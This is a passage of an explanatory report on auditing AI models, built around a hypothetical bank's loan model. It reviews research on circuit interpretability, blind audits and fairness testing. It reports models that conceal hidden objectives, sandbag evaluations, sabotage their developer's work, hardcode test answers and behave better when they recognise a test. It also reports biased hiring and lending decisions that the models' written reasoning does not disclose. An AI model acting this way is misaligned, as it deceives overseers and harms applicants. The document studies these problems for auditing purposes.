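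*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that performs the task. Passing is then not evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The proof relies on a few assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input. It shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it or that it would work on new prompts.

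Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models almost perfectly, even on prompts not used to train the map. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, so much of the match before then must have come from the map.

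Simple linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map therefore makes the test informative again, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and other researchers have found exceptions. If the bank reports that its model "matches the lending policy in 99% of interventions", an auditor should ask what kind of map the bank used and how well the same kind of map performed on a copy of the model with random weights.

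### Tests that a circuit can fail

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual expectations about circuits into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining parts should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
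- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing most connections that the testers had added at random.

Of the six circuits tested, two came from compiled transformers, where the right answer is known, and passed all three tests. In toy models, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed two tests and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The Mary and John circuit and the circuit for later years, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three.

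These two circuits are still far from arbitrary, since each was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the later-years circuit, and about a fifth from the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Every head in the Mary and John circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, so a diagram can have the right heads and still include connections that contribute almost nothing.

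A provider could help a flawed circuit pass the equivalence and independence tests by using very few prompts. A circuit passes these tests when they detect no significant problem, and a test on so few prompts rarely detects one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real problem. The auditor, not the provider, should therefore set the number of prompts.

### When two reviewed studies disagree

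Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn group multiplication. Group multiplication is the mathematics of combining operations, such as two shuffles of a deck of cards. In 2025, Wu and colleagues brought the two explanations into one framework and found that each was partly correct, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

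A supervisor inspecting the bank could not wait for a third study. The case also suggests that two auditors can disagree without either having made a mistake, so the supervisor would need to see how each of them worked.

Lan and colleagues propose audit guidelines for common problems. The last column of this table applies them to the loan model.

| Problem | Guideline | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
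| The explanation fails on other data | Test it on altered inputs and on data held back from the search | Try applications from another year or region |
| The researchers show only favourable examples | Use random or complete sets of data and report negative cases | List the applications on which the circuit and the model disagree |
| Nobody has run a sanity check | Run the method on a meaningless baseline and confirm that the results get worse | Repeat the search on copies with random weights |
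| The evidence is only a correlation | Use ablation, patching or tests of necessity and sufficiency | Ablate the heads as well as showing where they attend |
| The choice of corrupted prompt changes the result | Use several kinds of prompt and record how the results vary | Change the credit score, remove it, and swap in another applicant's name |

Lan and colleagues warn against using the guidelines as a definitive checklist, because passing one can create a false sense of rigour. They also think an audit system for this field should not be trusted until people have tested and refined it in practice. This advice is awkward for compliance work, where companies often want a checklist.

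Auditors also lack an agreed way to decide when two diagrams describe the same mechanism. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, propose describing each circuit by what its parts do and how they connect, so that people can compare circuits across models of different sizes. Such descriptions might show that two auditors had found the same procedure in different attention heads, even though the Jaccard index would count their results as complete disagreement.

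### What a certificate guarantees

Some researchers are trying to build stability into the search itself. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the data will not change which components a circuit includes. Their method runs any existing search tool on many random subsets of the data and makes no decision about components whose inclusion is unstable.

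A simplified example shows why this can produce a guarantee. Suppose each run uses a random tenth of the bank's prompts, and someone then changes three prompts. About 73% of the runs (0.9³) contain none of the three, so their results stay the same. A head that appeared in 95% of the original runs must still appear in at least 68%. If the circuit includes every head that appears in more than half of the runs, this head stays, whatever the three new prompts contain.

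The guarantee covers a limited number of additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. It does not cover a completely different population of applicants, a retrained model or a different ablation method. It also does not show that the caption describes the heads correctly, since a search can produce the same error every time.

*Certified Circuits* reports that its method produced circuits with up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components in tests on image classifiers and GPT-2. However, a more accurate circuit is not necessarily more faithful to the full model. In one example, the circuit for recognising an African crocodile kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out unstable ones that respond to birds. This makes the circuit better at detecting crocodiles, but if the full model sometimes relies on birds, the circuit omits something an auditor would want to know.

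The loan model could have the same problem. If an applicant's name affects only a few unusual cases, the heads that carry information about the name may appear in few runs, and the certified circuit would leave them out. The bank should also report the components that the method left undecided.

### Sparse networks and readable circuits

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most of the weights to zero. Pruning removes parts of a model until only a small working circuit remains, and the circuits it left in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, which is evidence that the models needed them.

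A small, readable circuit can still misdescribe the model. A researcher who replicated the work also found smaller circuits in most cases, but then tested the pruning procedure on the nonsense task of writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned it. The circuit for choosing correctly between "he" and "she" had about ten nodes. Because pruning can remove thousands of parts to get a desired answer, it may partly create the circuits it finds.

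The replication also tested whether pruned circuits behave like the full model on new prompts. The researcher pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points, using only sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the circuits chose the wrong pronoun when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right in 81% of those cases. Some nodes also had a different function in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

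This objection applies to pruning, not to sparse training itself. The damage from removing a circuit partly answers it, but a node can be necessary and still have a different role from the one in the diagram. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of pruned circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. That supports the case for sparse networks but does not show that pruning selects the right parts. A more direct remedy would be to ablate many different sets of nodes outside the circuit, including sets chosen to break it, so that the circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination.

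### What fifty prompts can show

Mahale tested the six-head circuit on 50 prompts. If the bank tested its fourteen-head circuit the same way and it gave the same answer as the model every time, the result would be weaker than it sounds.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

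(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The bank can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick estimate of this limit. If the bank processes 10,000 applications a year, the circuit could misdescribe up to about 580 of them.

| Prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
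|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 50 prompts would raise the limit from 5.8% to 9.1%. The limit for each group depends on the number of prompts from that group. If only ten of the bank's 50 applicants were from group B, that group's failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The calculation also assumes that the bank drew its prompts at random from the applications it wants to describe. Mahale's prompts came from only two templates, so they were not independent draws from ordinary English. Another thousand pairs of names in the same templates would give no assurance about a third template. Similarly, 3,000 applications from salaried employees would not support any limit for the self-employed.

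### What the file would have to record

For someone else to reproduce the bank's circuit, the file would need at least the following information. The examples are invented.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if any weight changes |
| Behaviour | The logit of "denied" minus the logit of "approved" after the last word |
| Prompts | The full text of 3,000 applications, how the bank selected them, and which ones it held back for testing |
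| Corrupted prompts | The same applications with the credit score changed to 780 |
| Parts | Attention heads at every position, with the MLPs left intact |
| Search | The software version, all settings, the random seed and the cut-off for including a head |
| Ablation | The average output over a named set of applications, applied to every head outside the circuit |
| Score | The formula, the order of averaging and the result for each application |
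| Stability | The average Jaccard index over 100 bootstrapped sets, and the results with other reasonable settings |
| Controls | Scores for random circuits of the same size and for copies of the model with random weights |
| Rivals and failures | Other circuits that scored about as well, and every application on which the circuit and the model disagreed |

The prompts contain applicants' financial details, so the bank might have to use synthetic applications or give the auditor access on its own premises.

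Rerunning the bank's analysis with its own prompts and settings can reveal mistakes and selective reporting. The auditor has to draw new applications and choose new settings to find out whether the explanation depends on those the bank used. If the new circuit differs from the old one, the auditor can use the record to change one setting at a time until the cause is clear.

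## Whether access to a model's internals helps auditors find faults

An auditor can test the bank's explanation by repeating its analysis. The auditor must also look for faults that nobody has mentioned, and it is less clear that a model's internal values help with that. Several research groups have tested this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them without telling them what the faults are.

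### Faults that a model conceals

The main argument for mechanistic evidence concerns concealment. Suppose that training has given a model a hidden objective, meaning a goal that its developers did not intend and that it does not reveal in tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such a model leaves the same test record as a model without the objective. Good results therefore cannot tell the two apart. The paper sorts the claims that governance asks developers to support by the evidence each one needs:

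| Claim | Behavioural tests | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or lack of robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The argument is sound if concealment is perfect. An auditor who thinks there is a 2% chance of a hidden objective should still think so after a million clean tests, because the tests would be clean whether or not the objective existed. But if a hidden objective showed in the model's output on one prompt in 1,000, there would be only a 5% chance of it not showing in 3,000 independent prompts, and a clean record would lower the auditor's estimate from 2% to about 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to a search of the model's internals that finds nothing.

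Both authors work for a company, Lexsi Labs. They concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap by itself, and they consider the objection that mechanistic evidence could prove as fragile as the tests it supplements. Circuits are unstable, which is a good reason to take that objection seriously. Their survey covers 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but they checked only four against the primary text.

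The paper's argument also offers little support for the diagram in the bank's file. It is mainly about rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as Article 55 of the AI Act and California's SB-53. Under Annex IV, the bank must provide information on accuracy, robustness and discrimination. According to the paper's table, the bank can support claims about bias and robustness with behavioural tests.

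### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit of a language model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. The audited model's training documents described 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for answers that recommend films. The audited model wrote answers to suit these preferences and concealed this.

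Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had both interpretability tools and access to the training data, while the fourth had neither. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the fourth, but searching the data could also have helped a lot, because its documents described the flaws the model was exploiting. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

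Marks later described semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, as a good baseline in this game, and concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than the researchers had realised. The interpretability tools were also not fully separate from the data, because the teams' sparse autoencoder had been trained on the same documents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches a recognisable concept.

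Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can attempt the same audit many times without remembering the answer. The agent solved the audit in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to its success. In one investigation, the agent suspected from internal evidence that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic used this audit while developing the agent, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

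The replication rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, a public Meta model. Simple behavioural methods failed to reveal the model's objective, but one learned feature was active when it added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, which were all planted flaws. The feature also responded to chemistry terms. The researchers already knew which flaws they had planted, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether finding the feature would have helped a team that did not know.

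The bank's auditor has reason to ask for the training data as well as the weights, because a lender's old decisions might reveal a pattern that would take weeks to trace through attention heads.

### Success with and without internal tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, separated the effect of the tools from that of the data. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to it. The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of up to ten final guesses was right.

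| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Needs internal values? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with openings written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the helper model chooses | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural test | No | 30.9% |
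| Answers after an internal push towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The honesty push was the worst of five internal tools. The others were a second kind of push, sparse autoencoders, a method that decodes intermediate layers into words, and a language model trained to describe internal values. How much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

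Additional evidence can make an auditor worse at finding faults. The honesty push often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Sometimes the evidence was good but the auditor misread it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The learned features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A compliance officer could easily misread a list of features from the loan model in the same way.

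Internal tools sometimes helped. One group of models criticised AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. For one such model, the auditor found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with learned features, and 15 with each of two of the behavioural tools. No internal tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor found that favouritism when the target model was asked to write as a user and wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic.

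These results count against the idea that auditors generally need internal access, but none of the five internal tools traced a circuit, and a more capable auditor might get more out of the same evidence, as *AuditBench* suggests. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. That matters for Seth and Sankarapu's argument, which is about proving that a fault is absent. They say they would reconsider their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without mechanistic evidence, but a 58% success rate with ten guesses is not yet routine.

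### When some of the models are clean

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability in a test, and three clean models that did not. A team of three or four auditors then spent up to 160 person-hours examining the five models with behavioural tests and linear probes of the models' internal activations. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any clean model was.

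The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. Random guessing would have given 2.5 correct classifications on average. The probes were more effective than the behavioural tests because they correctly indicated deception in one model across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors could not tell which results to trust. The people who built the models had tried to mislead the auditors, and succeeded with both kinds of evidence.

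The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the clean models too, so the auditors still got only two of the five right. Training was nevertheless the most effective method they tried for detecting sandbagging. An auditor who uses it must be able to change a model's weights but doesn't have to interpret them, so an auditor can have good reason to ask for the weights without wanting a circuit explanation.

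A model that does not hide its faults is much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless versions for comparison. One auditor, a researcher who does similar work before Anthropic's releases, correctly classified all five as saboteurs or harmless within two hours. The auditor used reports and transcripts from an automated behavioural test and had no evidence from the models' internals.

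The automated test did much worse alone, and its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two and usually flagged them individually, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts hid them. The auditor found these conversations by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An auditor of the loan model should likewise read some of the worst cases before trusting an average.

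### Queries and weights in small networks

Clinical prediction models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give the same auditor the same calculating tool with and without the weights. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Computation, not weight access*, using simulated data on patients with bleeding around the brain. They trained small networks to predict death and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

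The auditor's ability to calculate mattered far more than its access to the weights. With the weights and a tool for running code, it recovered the planted relationship in all 27 attempts. When the tool returned only predictions, the auditor still succeeded in all 12 attempts. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. It did much worse when it had to read the weights as plain text without running code. It succeeded with 353 weights, but with 3,457 it found one kind of relationship in only one of three attempts.

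Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used real data from a large stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and included eight models with no planted flaw. Each flaw was either a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. Using only the models' predictions, the language model auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and listed it first in 68 of those.

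The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor reported more problems per attempt in the clean models (17.3) than in the flawed ones (10.0). A bank that put such a list straight into its compliance file would make the real faults harder to find. A simple program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, although the people who wrote it knew what kinds to look for. The auditor's prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the experiment does not show how well the auditor would find an unexpected one.

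The stroke study tested access to weights only on two clean networks, where it made little difference to how accurately the auditor could describe them, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether weights help auditors find a planted flaw. The simulated networks do provide such evidence, but the largest had 38,401 weights, about 3,200 times fewer than GPT-2 small.

Queries may also work less well on language models because there are far more possible inputs. An auditor can vary twenty named inputs systematically, and if each is yes-or-no, there are only about a million combinations. There are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, with 50,000 possibilities for each token. If the bank used a scorecard or a small network with named inputs, queries would probably be enough for most purposes. With free-text applications, the auditor can try only some of the possible texts, and internal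 evidence might help the auditor choose which ones.

### Linear probes, learned features and circuits

A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to use internal values. If **h** is the list of values in one layer, the probe computes

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The probe gives no account of how the model computed **h**, so it is much less ambitious than a circuit explanation.

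Probes can be very effective at recognising harmful requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion weights. They trained the probe on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 from different sources, some worded to look more or less harmful than they were. The probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance.

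Classifiers that used several learned features were almost perfect on familiar requests but adapted less well to unfamiliar ones. The team had expected learned features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier based on a few clear concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made a broader comparison, with 113 classification datasets and two language models. Learned features outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

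One likely reason is that the features often don't match the concepts people hope to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known true features, and the sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

Marks disagreed with the DeepMind team about what its experiment had tested. Marks argued that the result is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular, because even perfect features might not produce a better classifier. Marks also thought that a probe used only to classify hardly counts as interpretability, and that interpretability is most useful when nobody has examples that isolate the problem. The bank could collect labelled applications and train a probe to detect whether the model recognises an applicant as self-employed, but it could not do this for a fault that nobody has thought of.

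Learned features have helped reveal flaws in data. The DeepMind team noticed that one feature separating its harmful and harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by checking for question marks. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, and the correction also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well.

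These experiments show that probes often beat learned features at detection, but none included a circuit, so it is still unknown whether probes would beat a good one. Probes and circuits also provide different evidence, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

When a fault is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if the probe is highly accurate. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. The probe could still save an auditor a lot of reading, but an alarm alone would not be enough to support an accusation.

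Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction partly because of results like these. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's disappointment with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. Learned features still reproduced the model's internal values with significant errors, and backup components made the effects of removing parts hard to interpret. The team now starts with simple methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and tries complex ones only when these fail. In a talk summarised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of DeepMind argued for choosing tasks on which researchers can measure whether a method works.

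This was one team's decision about how to spend its time, and the team did not call for an end to more ambitious work. Seth and Sankarapu describe Anthropic as an exception to the shift. But an auditor with a limited budget faces a similar choice, and the DeepMind approach seems sensible for the bank. The auditor would run the behavioural tests first, train a probe if they leave a specific question open, and trace a circuit only if the answer depends on how the model uses the information.

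### Internal evidence in developers' own audits

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how internal evidence can change a conclusion. According to the DeepMind team's account, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal values on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they repeated the tests and subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

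Without the internal evidence, the 0% would have looked like a success. That evidence helped by improving a behavioural test, so the 8% still measures what the model did, and the researchers only partly understood the mechanism. The DeepMind team warns that side effects are hard to rule out when an intervention changes behaviour, and in *AuditBench* a push towards honesty produced false confessions. An outsider would need the model's weights, or Anthropic's cooperation, to repeat the intervention and test other explanations.

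Internal evidence is less visible in the published findings on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports that two agents found notable behaviours in the model. One is the investigator agent from its auditing experiments, which has interpretability tools, and the other holds hundreds of probing conversations. The findings Anthropic describes as part of the published assessment came from the conversations, which anyone with access to the model could try to reproduce.

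Anthropic has also relied on its audits to conclude more broadly that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company. The exercise with three saboteurs tested whether those audits are reliable enough to support that conclusion. The auditor used only behavioural evidence, so its success supports only the behavioural part of the audit, and only for sabotage that the model does not try to hide.

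### What outside assessors can check

Outside assessors have had less access to models than the developers have. Seth and Sankarapu looked at the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 under which the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI test models before release. These agreements provided overwhelmingly behavioural access. The paper leaves out special one-off arrangements, and developers may since have agreed to more, so this describes ordinary practice in those years.

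A bank that runs its own model can give an auditor access to the weights more easily than these developers can. The auditor can use them on the bank's premises, and the bank has less reason to keep them secret if it started from a public model. Agreeing on what the auditor should do with the weights is harder than providing access.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme in which the developer claims that the model reliably behaves a certain way in a given situation, for example that it refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with a linear probe, a patching result, and a comparison showing that the relevant mechanism appeared during safety training. An independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The assessor then repeats the analysis inside a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that keeps the weights sealed, and publishes the result even if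 the evidence fails.

The pilot requires three kinds of evidence because any one of them could mislead. According to the paper, probes and smaller patching experiments are already feasible in an enclave for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but full patching of models with more than 405 billion is not. The paper also acknowledges that developers might train models to pass such checks.

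Another difficulty is that the scheme covers only claims the assessor can test on new examples. This excludes general assertions such as "The model has no hidden objective", unless someone first defines what would count as a sign of one. The pilot would therefore leave out the kind of claim that, according to its proposal, most needs mechanistic evidence. It would better suit the bank's claim about applicants' names, which an auditor can test on new applications.

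## What experiments show about finding unfair decisions

An auditor can test the bank's claim about names by running each application twice with different names and comparing the answers. Regulators have long tested people this way. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) reports that enforcers of American fair-housing law have compared the areas and homes that estate agents recommend to pairs of buyers who have similar backgrounds and needs but differ in race, gender or disability.

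### The same resume under two names

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how language models decide whether to interview job applicants. The study used about 110 real resumes of IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

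When Karvonen and Marks gave four public models a short prompt, the models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was 11 points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates with the same resumes. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. When gaps appeared, they always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference to the gaps.

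The three commercial models showed no race gap when asked to write out their reasoning first, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So an instruction unrelated to race can determine whether an auditor finds a race gap. If the bank tests its loan model with a two-line prompt and then uses it with three pages of lending policy, the test results may not apply to the system its customers deal with.

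The written reasoning did not reveal the gaps. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked at 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and again found none. In one case, the model gave reasonable-looking explanations for opposite decisions about a candidate with about twenty years in military and government IT. It recommended an interview under the name Tamika Williams because it judged the skills transferable, but rejected the same resume under the name Todd Baker, citing the lack of experience at modern technology companies.

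### Two larger tests in 2026

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for details that affect a model's decisions but that its stated reasons often omit. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes details that might affect the decision. For each detail, the software writes two versions of many applications, one emphasising the detail and one removing or reversing it, and counts how often the decision changes. It reports the detail if the effect is statistically significant and the detail appeared as a reason in the tested model's output for no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

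On Karvonen and Marks's resumes, this method found unmentioned gender gaps in five of seven models and race gaps in five, in the same directions as before. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues think they were smaller than the earlier ones because all their models reasoned in writing first, and because their strict statistics miss weaker effects.

They also tested 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. If a bank received 5,000 applications from women and 5,000 from men with identical finances, a gap of 2.8 points would mean 140 more approvals for women. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. Two Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, and three models favoured applicants with better English. Changing the names on applications would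 not reveal these last two effects, which could put recent immigrants at a disadvantage.

The models sometimes mentioned demographic factors in their written reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the loan task, Grok often added that such details were irrelevant. An auditor can't rely on that statement, because changing the detail may still change the decision.

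*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used a much larger set of 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. It followed the design of field experiments with employers, one of which found that large companies called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 points more often. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or gender.

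Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model. The good result for GPT-5.4-mini also comes from a single prompt that asked for a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in models that had looked fair with a simple prompt, so a bank could not rely on the GPT-5.4-mini result for its own prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reviews conflicting earlier results and suggests that the direction of gender bias may also depend on how the task and the job description are worded.

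### What name swaps and group rates can miss

These experiments all use a counterfactual test, which changes one detail, such as a name, keeps everything else the same and compares the decisions. Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gap. Suppose the bank's auditor runs 1,000 applications under a group A name and a group B name. The model approves 40 of them only under the group A name and 15 only under the group B name. The gap is (40 − 15) / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which both 2026 studies used, checks whether such an imbalance could be chance. With *b* and *c* as the two counts:

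χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 24² / 55 ≈ 10.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation here.

If both counts were 40, the gap would be zero and the test would find nothing, although the name would have decided the outcome for 80 applicants. In practice, Gao and colleagues report a race gap of 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but the decision differed within 3,643 pairs, or about 15%. Some of those differences may have nothing to do with race, because any change of wording can affect a borderline decision. An auditor could estimate how many by also swapping one group A name for another. An applicant refused because of an arbitrary reaction to her name has a complaint even if the group averages are equal.

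In a group-rate test, the auditor counts approvals among real applicants in each group and calculates a measure such as the selection-rate ratio. In Sutley, the invented town where the bank lends to anyone earning at least €30,000, a name swap would change no decisions because the rule ignores names, but the group rates would show the ratio of 0.60. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research on hiring software that found a system can disadvantage a group even when its inputs omit protected characteristics.

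Group approval rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose group B applicants have better finances on average, but the model marks them down because of their names. The two effects could cancel out, leaving both groups with a 50% approval rate. A name swap would still reveal the discrimination.

Comparing approval rates between groups also usually takes more applications than a counterfactual test, which compares each application with an altered copy of itself. With 100 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

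But it also depends on being able to change a person's race or sex on paper and leave everything else the same. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reports an objection by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that features researchers treat as effects of sex, for example, are part of what sex means socially. A woman's career break may be one such feature. If the auditor changes only her name, the test will not detect that a model penalises career breaks. An auditor of a loan model should therefore do both tests, and vary details such as career breaks and postcodes as well as names.

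### Changing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside four public models. They started with a separate set of invented scenarios that differed in the race or gender of the person described. For each layer, they averaged the model's internal values for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave a direction **u**, of length 1, that separates the groups. They then changed the internal values **v** at every layer and every word:

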